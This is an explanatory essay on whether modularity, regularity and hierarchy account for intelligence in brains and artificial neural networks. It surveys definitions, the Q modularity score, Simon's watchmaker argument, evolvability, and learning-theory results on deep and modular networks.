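# Hierarchy, Modularity and Regularity in Brains and Artificial Networks: Why They Are Thought to Matter for Intelligence

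## What modularity, regularity and hierarchy mean, and the claim made for them

Modularity, regularity and hierarchy describe how a network's parts fit together. A modular network has separable parts, a regular one follows repeated or smoothly varying patterns, and a hierarchical one has parts nested within larger parts. Biologists find all three in brains. Many neuroscientists, and many researchers in evolutionary computation, which solves design problems by simulating natural selection, think these properties account for much of the brain's intelligence.

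Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016), in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy*, call the three properties "key enablers of intelligence in animal brains". They make the remark in passing and support it with citations; their own experiments evolved small networks to solve logic problems. Salatiello (2026), in *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, gives a much longer defence of modularity alone, calling it "a fundamental principle underlying both natural and artificial intelligence". He starts with how little energy brains use. By his figures, training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, consumed 1,287 megawatt-hours, about 400 times what a 20-watt brain uses in its first 18 years. He holds that modular organisation accounts for much of the human advantage in learning and generalising. The energy figures alone don't show this, because a brain differs from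 GPT-3 in many ways and begins life with the results of a very long evolution.

### Artificial networks, learning and evolution

Much of the evidence comes from artificial neural networks, which are mathematical functions built from simple units loosely modelled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from other units by a weight, adds the products and a constant called a bias, and applies a fixed function f to the sum. In symbols, the output of unit j is y_j = f(Σ w_ij y_i + b_j), where w_ij is the weight on the connection from unit i. A weight of zero is equivalent to no connection, so the pattern of non-zero weights is the network's wiring diagram. The weights and biases together determine what the network computes.

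Researchers have two main ways of finding good weights. One is gradient descent, which begins with random weights and a measure of error, the loss L. The computer uses calculus to find how fast the loss changes as each weight changes. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, replacing w with w − η ∂L/∂w, where η sets the size of the step. It repeats this many times on batches of examples.

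Simulated evolution needs no derivatives. The computer creates a population of random networks, scores each on a task, copies the better ones with random changes (mutations), and repeats this for many generations. Mutations can add or delete connections as well as adjust weights, so evolution can search among wiring diagrams. Gradient descent ordinarily works within a diagram that a designer has fixed.

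### Lipson's three definitions

The engineer Hod Lipson, in *Principles of Modularity, Regularity, and Hierarchy for Scalable Systems*, gave each property a short definition:

- Functional modularity is the localisation of a function in one part of a structure.
- Structural regularity is the compressibility of the structure's description.
- Hierarchy is the recursive composition of structure or function, in which parts make up larger parts, which make up larger parts again.

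Lipson also proposed a way to measure each property. Modularity can be illustrated by a system whose performance is ab + cd, where the letters stand for adjustable parameters. The effect of changing a depends on b but not on c or d, so {a, b} and {c, d} are two modules. Adding a small term such as 0.1bc makes the modules interact weakly, and increasing it to 10bc makes them interact so strongly that they are no longer separate. Lipson would detect these interactions from the second derivatives of performance with respect to pairs of parameters, which are zero for pairs that do not interact.

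He measures regularity as the inverse of the length of a structure's description, or of its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest program that produces the structure. Repetition, symmetry, self-similarity and smoothness all shorten the description. No general procedure computes Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so researchers approximate it. He measures hierarchy by how closely the distribution of path lengths between pairs of elements follows a power law, in which each doubling of length makes a path rarer by the same factor.

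Writers often confuse modularity with regularity, and Lipson uses a car to show the difference. The carburettor is a module because its function is localised and a mechanic can fit a newer design without disturbing the rest of the engine. The car has only one engine, one carburettor and one transmission, so its modularity here involves no repetition. The bonnet is regular, since its smooth curve takes little information to describe, but it contains no modules.

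Modularity and regularity are confused because modules are often reused. A part that works on its own makes a good building block, so designers copy it. Copying makes the parts less independent, since a change to a shared design alters every place that uses it. A recurring pattern can suggest that the repeated part has a function, but doesn't prove it. *A Review of Modularization Techniques in Artificial Neural Networks* (Amer and Maul, 2019) includes "replicable" in its definition of a module, but the first carburettor was a module before anyone made a second one. Evidence that brains repeat a circuit many times is therefore evidence of regularity, and a separate test is needed to find out whether each copy has its own function.

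### How strict a definition of modularity?

Researchers agree less about what modularity means than Lipson's one-line definition suggests. Sun and Guyon (2023), in *Modularity in Deep Learning*, found that definitions in different fields require modules to interact little, to specialise, or to be things engineers can reuse, recombine or replace. Most authors insist on only one or two of these. Béna (2026), in a doctoral thesis, likewise notes that modularity is treated as a foundation of intelligence even though its definition varies from field to field.

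Sun and Guyon call an entity modular if it breaks down into sub-entities, which is the core that all the definitions share. By this definition, all modern neural networks are modular to some extent. Salatiello also uses the term broadly, counting the layers and even the single units of a network as "implicit" modules. If a single unit is a module, the claim that intelligence depends on modularity can hardly be false, but it is also not very informative.

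Mayer, Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, define a module much more strictly. In their strongest sense, a module has a distinct function, solves a recurring subtask, combines usefully with other modules, and hides its internal details behind an interface. They add that biological modules often lack a distinct function. Under this definition the claim is substantive, and brains might not fit it.

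Philosophers and psychologists use "modularity" in another sense, which comes from Jerry Fodor's book *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* describes a Fodorian module as fast, automatic and "informationally encapsulated", meaning roughly that it cannot draw on the rest of what a person knows. Hearing speech is automatic in that native speakers of English cannot choose to hear English speech as mere noise. Encapsulation concerns the information available to a process, so a wiring diagram alone cannot show whether a process is encapsulated.

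### The Q score

Network scientists work with a structural definition: a module is a group of units with dense connections among themselves and sparse connections to the rest of the network. Their usual measure is the Q score, the share of a network's connections that fall inside modules, minus the share expected by chance. For a network with m undirected connections,

Q = Σ [L/m − (d/2m)²],

where the sum runs over the modules, L is the number of connections inside a module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to its units. The squared term is the chance level. It comes from imagining that someone cuts every connection in half and rejoins the halves at random, so that each unit keeps as many connections as it had.

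Two triangles joined by a single edge have seven edges, three in each triangle plus the bridge, and so fourteen edge ends. Each triangle holds seven of those ends, or half, so we would expect a quarter of the edges to fall inside it by chance. The actual share is 3/7, so the modularity of this division is Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 5/14, or about 0.36. Treating the whole network as one module gives Q = 1 − 1 = 0. Removing the bridge and keeping each triangle as a module gives Q = 2 × (3/6 − 1/4) = 0.5.

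The 0.5 is the highest possible score for two equal groups. Béna and Goodman (2021) note in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization* that the maximum Q for g equal groups is 1 − 1/g, so a score of 0.45 is nearly perfect for two groups but only half the maximum for ten. Q also depends on how the network is divided. Researchers usually look for the division with the highest Q, and they use approximate methods because even a small network has too many possible divisions to try.

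### Why a high Q does not show separate functions

Q depends only on the connections in a network, not on the signals they carry. Béna and Goodman built a simple test of how much this matters. They joined two densely wired sub-networks of 100 units each and varied p, the fraction of possible connections between them that were present. Each sub-network received an image of one handwritten digit. The whole network had to output the first digit if both were odd or both even, and the second digit otherwise. In an ideal division of labour, each sub-network would recognise its own digit and send the other only whether it was odd or even.

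For this design Q = ½ (1 − p)/(1 + p). The two researchers measured specialisation by retraining a small readout from each side, by finding which weights sufficed to recognise each digit, and by checking how far each side's activity depended on each digit. On the first and last measures, specialisation began to rise only when Q passed 0.49, where fewer than about 1 in 100 of the possible cross-connections existed. The weight-based measure rose earlier but stayed low until Q reached about 0.4. At Q = 0.35, close to the score of the two triangles, there was little or no specialisation. This is less surprising given that a Q of 0.35 still leaves roughly 1,800 connections in each direction to carry a one-bit message.

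A later version with 25 units per module, reported in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (Béna and Goodman, 2025), again found only weak specialisation above a Q of 0.4. These are toy networks with two modules, so we cannot use them to estimate how often the modules of a real brain have separate functions, but they do show that wiring alone is not enough to identify function. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that when designers force a network's weights into clusters, its accuracy falls and the clusters still lack meaningful roles.

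The opposite mismatch is also possible, where a network separates its tasks but its individual units do not. Suppose one task depends on the sum of two units' activities and another on their difference. Both units serve both tasks, so no grouping of units separates the tasks. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees, however, gives each task its own direction. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, looked for this kind of hidden separation by first reordering a network's units, then rotating its space of activity, and then applying a wider class of linear transformations. Their test was double dissociation, which comes from the study of brain injury. It requires that disabling part A harms task A but not task B, and that disabling part B does the reverse.

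In one type of network trained on 11 cognitive tasks, the score for double dissociation between two unrelated tasks was 0.00 when individual units were disabled. It rose to 0.37 with rotation and 0.47 with the wider class. A freer search should produce some increase, and two tasks with nothing in common are the easiest pair to separate. But the effect appeared when the parts found by the search were disabled, which a statistical pattern alone would not guarantee. Whether to call a direction in a space of activity a "module" is partly a matter of taste, but it is not a module in the sense that Q measures.

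### Three senses of hierarchy

Hilgetag and Goulas (2020), in *‘Hierarchy’ in the organization of brain networks*, argue that neuroscientists use "hierarchy" in several inconsistent ways and conclude that the concept is ill defined. At least three uses matter here.

Lipson uses hierarchy in the nested sense, in which small modules make up larger ones. Mayer and colleagues define a hierarchical system as one composed of subsystems that are themselves hierarchical, down to some lowest level. A modular network need not be hierarchical in this sense, since it may have only one layer of modules.

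Hierarchy can mean a series of processing stages, in which a signal passes through successive steps from input to output. Pathak, Menon and Sinha (2024) note that scientists often draw nervous systems this way, with each layer transforming the result of the one before. A hierarchy of this kind need not have modules within modules.

In the remaining sense of hierarchy, a unit or brain area ranks high if it can affect much of the network. Burnston and Haueis, in *Evolving Concepts of “Hierarchy” in Systems Neuroscience*, call this notion "logically distinct" from the older one, in which higher areas handle more abstract representations.

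Mengistu and colleagues define hierarchy as nesting but measure it chiefly as inequality of influence. They calculate each unit's influence, C(i), as the average of 1/distance to every other unit, following the direction of the connections and counting unreachable units as zero. The hierarchy score is the sum of the differences between the highest influence and each unit's influence, divided by N − 1, where N is the number of units. A star, in which one central unit sends a connection to each of the others, has C = 1 at the centre and 0 elsewhere, so it gets the maximum score of 1 despite having no nested modules. A network in which every unit has equal influence scores 0, even if its modules are nested. The researchers also counted how many sub-problems of the task each network solved internally, which is closer to their definition, so their conclusions do not rest on the influence score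 alone.

### The benefits claimed

Evolutionary researchers put the most stress on evolvability, meaning how quickly a population adapts to a new environment. If functions sit in separate modules, a mutation can improve one without damaging the others. According to Lipson, regularity and hierarchy also contribute. A regular structure is compressible, so it can grow large while its description stays short, and a hierarchical structure lets evolution build with units that already work.

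Salatiello extends the case to learning within a lifetime. He argues that modular networks need fewer examples and cope better with new combinations of familiar parts, an ability called compositional generalisation. For example, a network with one module for colour and another for shape could recognise a white cube after seeing only white spheres and red cubes. But his survey finds that these gains appear when the designers know the structure of the task and can assign modules to its subtasks. When the designers don't supply that structure, the modules often fail to specialise and bring no consistent improvement.

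Another supposed benefit of modularity is that it helps networks retain old skills. Ordinary networks are prone to catastrophic forgetting, the loss of an old skill when they learn a new one, because the new training changes weights that the old skill depends on. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) gives protection against this as one reason to build modular systems. If each task has its own weights, and only that task's training can change them, learning one task cannot interfere with another. However, this requires some way to tell the tasks apart, and a network that kept every task wholly separate could not use one skill to help learn another.

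Modularity may also save resources. Biological connections take energy and material to build, maintain and use, and a modular layout can work with fewer and shorter ones. In artificial systems, the saving comes from routing, which activates only a few modules for each input.

### Origin, benefit and necessity

People who argue for the claim often conflate three questions: why such structure arises, whether it helps once it exists, and whether intelligence requires it.

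Answering one of these questions need not answer the others. Mengistu and colleagues point out that even if evolution favours hierarchy for its evolvability, this cannot explain how hierarchy began, since a good deal of it must exist before selection can act on the advantage. They propose that it began because connections carry a cost. Mayer and colleagues discuss the possibility that in many natural networks hierarchy is a by-product of random growth. A structure may or may not be useful for thought, whether it arose by accident or evolved to save wiring.

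To show that a property is beneficial, researchers need to compare networks that differ in that property and in as little else as possible. This is hard because modular and hierarchical networks also tend to be sparse, meaning they have few of the possible connections. Mengistu and colleagues concede that sparsity might explain some or even all of the faster adaptation they observed.

The claim that the three properties are necessary is the strongest and the hardest to support. Lipson himself calls them "desired, though not necessary". He illustrates this with a puzzle in which L-shaped tiles must cover a four-by-six grid, which can be done with either a regular arrangement or a less regular one. Salatiello acknowledges a rival view from machine learning, that progress comes from larger models and more data and that built-in structure may even hold a system back.

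*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) asks which properties of the brain are critical for human intelligence and which are accidents of evolution. It treats modularity as a strong candidate for the first group because nearly every healthy human brain shows the same broad division of functions. This universality is weak evidence, since all vertebrate brains have two hemispheres and few people would conclude that intelligence needs exactly two. Artificial networks offer a better test because their connections have no metabolic demands. If they develop modules anyway, the demands of the task may be enough to produce them. A capable network without modules would be evidence that intelligence doesn't require them, provided that the definition of a module is strict enough for some network to lack them.

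## Theoretical arguments: assembly, evolution and learning

Theorists have argued that structured systems are quicker to assemble, easier for evolution to improve, and able to learn from fewer examples. A system could have one of these advantages without the others, and each argument depends on assumptions about the parts, the mutations or the task.

### Simon's watchmakers

The social scientist Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, imagined two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, whose watches have about 1,000 parts each. Tempus adds the parts one by one, and if the phone rings before he has finished, the watch falls apart. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch, so when the phone rings he loses only his work on the unit he is assembling.

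Suppose the chance of a call is p = 0.01 each time either man adds a part. Tempus must add 1,000 parts in a row without a call, which happens in about 43 of every million attempts. Hora needs only ten in a row and succeeds nine times out of ten, but he must complete 111 assemblies per watch (100 small subassemblies, ten larger units and the watch itself). Getting k in a row takes an average of [(1 − p)^−k − 1]/p additions. Tempus therefore needs about 2.3 million additions per watch. Hora needs 10.6 per assembly, or about 1,170 per watch, so he is roughly 2,000 times as fast. Simon estimated about 4,000, mainly because he counted only five additions for each of Hora's attempts, whereas a successful attempt takes ten.

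The ratio depends heavily on how often the phone rings. With one call per 1,000 additions, Tempus takes only about one and a half times as long as Hora. With fewer than about one call per 5,000 additions, Tempus finishes first, since his watch takes 1,000 steps and Hora's takes 1,110.

In Simon's biological version of the story, the parts are molecules or cells that meet by chance, and an interruption is anything that scatters them before they form a stable combination. No designer is necessary, because stable combinations last long enough to combine again. Simon concluded that hierarchies are common because, among complex forms, they "are the ones that have the time to evolve".

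The argument assumes that stable intermediate parts exist. Hora's subassemblies hold together on the bench, but a tenth of an eye might not survive on its own, or be any use to an animal if it did. Another of Simon's examples is a safe with ten dials, each with 100 settings. A blind search for the combination takes 50 billion billion tries on average. If the safe is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, about 500 tries are enough. Without the clicks, having separate dials doesn't help a burglar. Likewise, evolution can build a complex organ in stages only if the stages are themselves stable or useful.

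In Simon's story, Hora's finished watches are no better than Tempus's. The story gives a reason for hierarchical systems to be common, but it doesn't give us grounds to expect a hierarchical brain to think better than a non-hierarchical one of the same size.

### Near-decomposability

Simon also described how hierarchical systems behave once they exist. He pictured a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, fairly good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions that split each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, each room settles to a single temperature within hours, but differences between rooms take days to even out. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the temperatures will change.

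Suppose two rooms contain two cubicles each, and every cubicle has a heat capacity of one unit. Heat flows at 100 units per degree of difference across the partition within each room, and at 1 unit per degree across the single stretch of wall where the rooms meet. The temperature difference within a room then decays at a rate of about 200, and the difference between the rooms at a rate of about 1. Simon called such systems nearly decomposable. In the short run each part behaves almost independently of the others, and in the long run it depends on them only through aggregates such as average temperature.

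People can understand, repair or improve a nearly decomposable system one part at a time. Simon accepted that such systems are "vanishingly few" among all imaginable systems, but he thought they were common in nature. Chemical bonds are one of his examples. The covalent bonds that hold a molecule's atoms together are eight to ten times as strong as the hydrogen bonds that often link molecules, so a chemist can usually treat the molecule as a unit.

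The idea carries over less clearly to brains. A weak flow of heat always has a weak effect, whereas a nerve cell or an artificial unit can respond strongly to a small signal. In Béna and Goodman's two-module networks, the modules failed to specialise even when most of the possible connections between them were missing. Sparse connections between two brain regions are therefore poor evidence that the regions work independently. Simon himself remarked that nerve cells, like telephone wires, allow strong and specific interactions over great distances, so cells that sit close together need not form a subsystem.

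### Mutations with many effects

Organisms inherit a working design and change it by mutation, rather than forming from loose parts in each generation. A single gene often influences several traits (pleiotropy). Pavlicev and Wagner (2012) ask how probable adaptation is when some traits have to change while others have to stay as they are.

Wagner and Altenberg (1996), in *Complex Adaptations and the Evolution of Evolvability*, argued that whether random variation can produce improvements depends on the genotype-phenotype map, which is how changes in genes translate into changes in the organism. They drew partly on computer science. In 1959 R. M. Friedberg tried to evolve computer programs by mutating their code, but the mutations effectively randomised what the programs did. In 1992 John Koza succeeded by recombining whole branches of a program's parse tree, the diagram of how its expressions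 nest inside one another. Both men applied variation and selection to programs, but they represented the programs differently, so random alterations produced different kinds of change.

Wagner and Altenberg call a map from genes to traits modular if each gene's effects fall mainly on traits that serve the same function. The Q score of a wiring diagram does not measure this kind of modularity. They argue that it is valuable because an improvement to one part of a system must not, on average, undo past improvements elsewhere. Suppose a mutation improves the eye but also alters ten other traits that are already close to their best, with an independent 50% chance of harming each. The chance that it harms none of them is 1 in 1,024. A mutation that affects only the eye cannot harm the other traits.

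They cited the fruit fly's *eyeless* gene as a striking example. In 1995 Halder and colleagues activated the gene outside its usual location, and extra eyes grew on the flies' wings, legs and antennae. These eyes had a cornea, pigment and light receptors, and they responded electrically to light. Changing where one gene was active had produced eyes in new places with the relations among their parts intact.

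A modular map helps only if its modules match the changes that the environment favors. Genes that lengthen the arms and legs together form a module, but that module does not help an animal that needs longer arms and shorter legs. Wagner and Altenberg accept this condition. Following the zoologist Rupert Riedl, they hold that the genetic grouping of traits has to match their functional grouping.

The size of the advantage is also uncertain. H. Allen Orr predicted that organisms with more traits adapt more slowly, a "cost of complexity". In *Modularity and the Cost of Complexity*, Welch and Waxman (2003) changed Orr's model in several ways, including making gene effects modular, so that each mutation affects only a few traits. These changes reduced the cost only to a limited extent, although one would expect modularity to remove much of it.

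### Selection for a benefit that comes later

Modular gene effects may help a lineage to adapt, but that does not explain how they evolved. Two animals can have identical bodies and differ only in what their future mutations would do. They are equally likely to survive and breed, so selection cannot directly favour the one with the better genotype-phenotype map. Wagner and Altenberg write that modularity is "not the property of any given individual", and it can evolve only through its association with something under direct selection.

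One possible association is hitchhiking, in which a gene that makes good mutations more likely elsewhere in the genome sometimes sits near one of them and spreads along with it. But sexual reproduction shuffles genes in every generation and soon separates the two. Wagner and Altenberg report that this kind of selection works only without such shuffling, which is a serious restriction because most animals reproduce sexually.

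Wagner and Altenberg discuss another mechanism, in which the benefit is immediate. When the environment favours a change in one trait but penalises any change in another, genes that weaken the link between the two are useful because they let the first trait change without altering the second. In a simulation with 100 genes and a population of 200, this kind of selection increased the new variation available to the changing trait. The increase continued for about 4,000 generations and was much slower than the evolution of the trait itself. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but Wagner and Altenberg say they do not know whether the conditions for it are common in nature.

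Altenberg proposed another route, through the addition of new genes. Genomes keep gaining genes with varied effects, and those that supply useful variation without disturbing traits that already work are more likely to persist. Over time, the retained genes would tend to affect only a few traits each, even if new genes do not. Mengistu and colleagues avoid the difficulty differently, by proposing that each connection carries a fitness penalty, so that an individual with less wiring benefits directly.

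### What reuse and separation cost

Lipson points out that modularity and regularity are in tension, because reuse couples all the places that share a part. In software, for example, the more places call a function, the harder it is to change the function without breaking one of them.

This coupling is harmful when the places need different changes. If an animal's left and right legs share one genetic description, a single mutation can lengthen both, and the animal would probably be worse off if they varied separately. But if its front and hind limbs share a description, the coupling becomes a handicap when the front limbs have to become wings. Evolution can overcome this by making the copies less alike. Wagner and Altenberg note that new body structures very often arise when repeated elements become different from one another, as the body segments of insects did. So regularity can come first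 and give way to modularity later, and studying the finished organism may not reveal which of them helped it evolve.

Lipson also describes a trade-off between modularity and performance. An integrated design can pass information, energy and materials directly between parts, while a modular design has to send them through an interface. Manufacturers often merge several components into one piece to save money or improve performance. Lipson thinks integration often works better in the short term, and modularity works better over longer periods in which the design has to keep adapting. Similarly, Tempus's method of building watches without subassemblies puts him at little disadvantage when he is rarely interrupted.

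This makes it hard to argue that intelligence requires modules. If a task never changes and designers care only about performance on it, an integrated network may well be the better solution. The evolutionary argument applies to systems that have to keep changing, such as animals, but not to a network that stays fixed after training.

### Functions built from functions

Learning theory studies how large a network must be, and how many examples it needs, to solve a given task. The main obstacle is the curse of dimensionality, the exponential growth in difficulty as the number of inputs rises. With ten sample points per input, measuring every combination takes 100 measurements for two inputs and 100 million for eight.

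Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, proved that deep networks can escape the curse for functions made up of simpler functions. Their main example has eight inputs:

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₃(h₂₁(h₁₁(x₁, x₂), h₁₂(x₃, x₄)), h₂₂(h₁₃(x₅, x₆), h₁₄(x₇, x₈)))

The seven small functions each take only two inputs and form a binary tree, like the matches in a knockout tournament. The whole function is hierarchical in the nested sense, because it is a composition of smaller compositions. A network that follows the tree is also hierarchical in the sense that it processes its inputs in stages.

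They compared a shallow network, which has one layer of units between input and output, with a deep network that follows the tree. Let n be the number of inputs and ε the largest error that we will accept anywhere. Let m be the smoothness of the function, meaning the number of times we can differentiate it and still get continuous, bounded results. The number of units N that guarantees this accuracy is

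- shallow: N = O(ε^(−n/m))
- deep: N = O((n − 1) ε^(−2/m))

where O means "up to a constant factor". For 8 inputs, smoothness 2 and an error of 0.1, and with the constants ignored, the shallow network needs 0.1^(−4) = 10,000 units and the deep network needs 7 × 0.1^(−1) = 70. For 16 inputs the shallow figure rises to 100 million, and the deep figure only to 150.

The proof of the deep bound applies the shallow bound with n = 2 to each of the n − 1 small functions in the tree, since each has two inputs. Because these functions are smooth, a small error in the input of one causes at most a proportionate error in its output, so the errors remain bounded as they pass up the tree.

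The comparison is uneven because the deep bound covers only functions with this tree structure, while the shallow bound covers the worst case among all smooth functions of n inputs. A shallow network might compute some tree-structured functions with far fewer units than this bound. Addition, for example, breaks down into a tree of pairwise sums, but depth gives no advantage in computing it. To show a real gap, Poggio and colleagues cite proofs about particular functions. In one, Matus Telgarsky found classification problems that a deep network solves without error but a shallow network cannot approximate well without exponentially many units.

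The deep network's wiring only has to contain the function's tree, although the extra connections add weights to train. *New Approximation Results and Optimal Estimation for Fully Connected Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives a related result for networks in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. For functions composed of simpler ones, how fast the error falls with more examples depends on the largest number of inputs to any one of the simpler functions, not on the total number of inputs. These results are good evidence for the value of depth, but they do not show that a network needs sparse or modular wiring.

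Poggio and colleagues' theorem also shows that suitable weights exist, but not whether gradient descent can find them or how many examples that would take.

### How many examples a hierarchical task needs

Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, studied how many examples a network needs to learn an artificial task called the random hierarchy model, which works like a simple grammar. Each class label has m alternative "spellings", each a string of s high-level features. Each of those features has m spellings made of lower-level features, and so on down through L levels. The network receives only the bottom row of d = s^L features and has to recover the label. The researchers choose the spelling rules at random, except that no string can spell two different things.

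One of their settings had eight classes, three levels, strings of two features and eight spellings for everything. The bottom row then has only eight features, but there are 8^8, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. In general the number of inputs is n_c m^((d−1)/(s−1)), where n_c is the number of classes, and this grows exponentially with d. In experiments with two-level tasks, shallow networks had to see a sizeable fraction of all possible inputs before they learned. Networks with more layers than the task had levels needed only about

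P* = n_c m^L

examples. In the setting with eight classes this is 8 × 8³ = 4,096. Since L grows only as the logarithm of d, P* is a power of d and not an exponential function of it.

The saving comes from synonyms, which are different pairs of low-level features that encode the same higher-level feature. Exchanging synonyms never changes the label, so they occur equally often with any given class, while pairs that are not synonyms usually do not. A learner that counted these occurrences could identify the synonyms and replace each pair with a symbol for the feature it encodes, halving the length of the input. Repeating this at every level would lead to the label.

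With too few examples, random fluctuations in the counts hide the differences. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated the relative size of the true differences as (m^L/mv)^(−1/2), where v is the number of distinct features at each level, and that of the fluctuations as (P/n_c mv)^(−1/2) for P examples. The two are equal when P = n_c m^L, which is the number of examples the deep networks needed. They also found that, at about the same number of examples, the inner layers of the trained networks stopped responding to the exchange of synonyms.

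To produce this result, a deep network needs more than a hierarchical task. It also needs clues to the intermediate steps and a training method that can use them. In a variant of the task, Cagnetta and colleagues kept the levels but chose rules that made every low-level string equally common in every class, so counting the strings gave no information about the class. Deep networks stayed close to chance in many cases, even when they had trained on more than 90 per cent of all possible inputs. Deep networks also failed to overcome the curse of dimensionality in a "lazy" training regime, in which the weights change so little that the network never develops new internal features, even when the architecture matched the task.

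Fully connected networks succeeded as well as networks that process local patches, provided they were deep enough. A network can therefore benefit from the hierarchy in a task even if its designer doesn't build the grouping of inputs into the wiring.

### Modular learners and modular tasks

The corresponding argument for modularity comes from Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*. They considered tasks in which the answer is a sum of contributions,

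y(x) = (1/√k) Σ y_j(U_jᵀx),

where x has m dimensions and there are k modules. (Here m is the size of the input, not smoothness or the number of synonyms.) Each U_j reduces the input to a small number b of dimensions before the function y_j acts on it. The modular learner in their analysis has the same form, and the non-modular one is an ordinary network without separate modules.

In their model, the number of examples that the ordinary network needs grows exponentially with m. The number that the modular network needs does not depend on m, at least once there are more training examples than network parameters. Each module only has to learn a function of b variables, however many dimensions the whole task has.

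The assumptions behind this result are strong, as Boopathy and colleagues say. The exponential growth for ordinary networks follows from an assumption, taken from earlier work, that the number of ways a task can vary grows exponentially with its dimension. The model also treats a network's output as a linear function of its parameters, so the features are fixed in advance. This excludes feature learning, which determined whether networks succeeded in the random hierarchy model. The theory may therefore underestimate what an ordinary network can do with a modular task.

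Boopathy and colleagues also tested the theory on real networks. On a task built from sine waves, a modular network with random starting weights did worse than an ordinary network. It had the right number of modules, but they did not start out pointing in the right directions, and gradient descent had trouble correcting them. The researchers then added a step before training, in which they calculated how large the weights would have to be to fit the data along different directions, and searched for directions that kept the weights small. They reasoned that data are harder to fit along the wrong directions. Networks that started from the directions found this way needed fewer examples than ordinary networks or modular networks with random starting weights. They were also better at identifying several images presented together, including combinations of classes that they had not met in training.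 The number of examples they needed still rose with the size of the task, contrary to the theory. Boopathy and colleagues attributed this to the difficulty of training modular networks in high dimensions.

Learning the modules may itself require many examples. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, trained networks with four inputs and four outputs, where each output depended on only one input. The obvious solution has four separate channels, but ordinary training produced networks that mixed the inputs and then separated them again. Separate channels appeared when the researchers added noise that grew with each unit's activity, as it does in real neurons. This suggests that such noise may be another origin of modular structure. But the number of examples required for modules to emerge grew exponentially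 with the number of independent parts of the task. Networks that had the modules from the start generalised well beyond their training data.

These findings suggest that modularity can shift the work of learning to finding the right modules, rather than eliminate it. If a designer or a long evolutionary history has already found them, an individual learner gains a great deal. Qian and colleagues suggest that animals may be in this situation, since evolved processes guide their brains to become modular early in development. A learner that has to discover the modules itself may save little on its first task, and would make up for the extra work only on later tasks with the same parts.

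### Shared weights and symmetry

Regularity helps a learner when the task has a symmetry, meaning a change to the input that leaves the correct answer the same. For example, eight lights in a circle, each on or off, can form 2^8 = 256 patterns. If rotating a pattern never changes the correct answer, the patterns fall into 36 groups, each containing all the rotations of one pattern. A learner that uses the symmetry needs only one example from each group, or 36 in total, to settle every case, while a learner that memorises patterns needs all 256.

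A network has this knowledge built in if it uses the same weights at every position. A unit that detects two adjacent lights has a copy at each of the eight positions, and a final step adds up their outputs regardless of position. What the network learns about a pattern in one place therefore applies everywhere. It also has fewer weights to learn, because the eight detectors share one set. Convolutional networks, widely used for images, share weights in this way.

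Eight rotations can reduce the number of examples by a factor of eight at most, and here the factor is about seven. With n lights there are 2^n patterns and n rotations, so at least 2^n/n groups remain, and that number still grows exponentially. Poggio and colleagues similarly argue that sharing weights helps networks in general, but does not give the exponential reduction that comes from using small local functions arranged in a hierarchy.

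Cagnetta and colleagues concluded that sharing weights would not change the number of examples needed in a simplified version of their task. A network with shared weights could pool its evidence about synonyms from every position. Pooling would reduce random fluctuations, but it would dilute the true differences between classes by the same factor, because a string that points to one class in one position may point to another class elsewhere.

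Sharing weights does harm when it imposes a symmetry that the task doesn't have. A handwritten 6 turned upside down looks like a 9, so a network whose answer stays the same when an image is rotated can't tell the two digits apart, however many examples it sees.

### Does the world have matching structure?

All the learning results depend on a match between the learner and the task. The tree bound assumes a function that breaks down into small pieces, the result for modular learners assumes a task made of separate contributions, and the result for shared weights assumes a true symmetry. The theorems cannot show that real tasks have these properties, so other evidence is needed.

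Cagnetta and colleagues note that ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has an effective dimension of about 50. A task of that dimension with no special structure would need more than 10^20 examples, but machine learning succeeds on ImageNet with about 10^7. Learnable tasks must therefore be highly structured, which is some evidence that they are hierarchical but does not establish it. The researchers also applied their formula to CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. With three levels and 5 to 15 synonyms, the formula predicts that roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples are needed, comparable to what modern networks need. This agreement is only weak support, because the range is wide and the researchers chose those values because they seemed reasonable, without measuring them in the images.

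A more direct argument appeals to physics. Physical interactions are mostly local, and many natural processes have simple descriptions at each of a series of scales. Objects contain parts that are themselves objects, and the statistics of natural images look similar at different magnifications. Poggio and colleagues find this argument unsatisfactory because their theorem concerns the question asked about an image, which may lack a parts-within-parts structure even when the image has one. They add that purely local rules, such as those of the Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid responds only to its neighbours, can in principle simulate any physical process. Locality in physics therefore doesn't guarantee that a short hierarchical computation will answer the questions we care about.

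They offer a different conjecture, that the structure of the tasks comes from our own brains. A neuron can connect to only a small fraction of the others, so brains have to solve problems by combining local computations. Such computations were good enough for the problems that mattered in evolution, and the way the brain works then shaped human language and the questions people think worth asking. If this is right, tasks set by humans will suit hierarchical networks, but that would be little evidence that intelligence in general needs hierarchy. The argument would also be circular as an explanation of the brain, because the tasks would get their structure from the brain's wiring.

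Simon raised a similar doubt. He argued that we can describe the world in simple terms because most things are only weakly connected to most other things, which he called the "empty world hypothesis". But he recognised that complex systems without a hierarchy might escape our notice because we cannot understand them. He thought his watchmaker argument gave some independent reason to expect real hierarchies, but said that this "may not be the whole truth".

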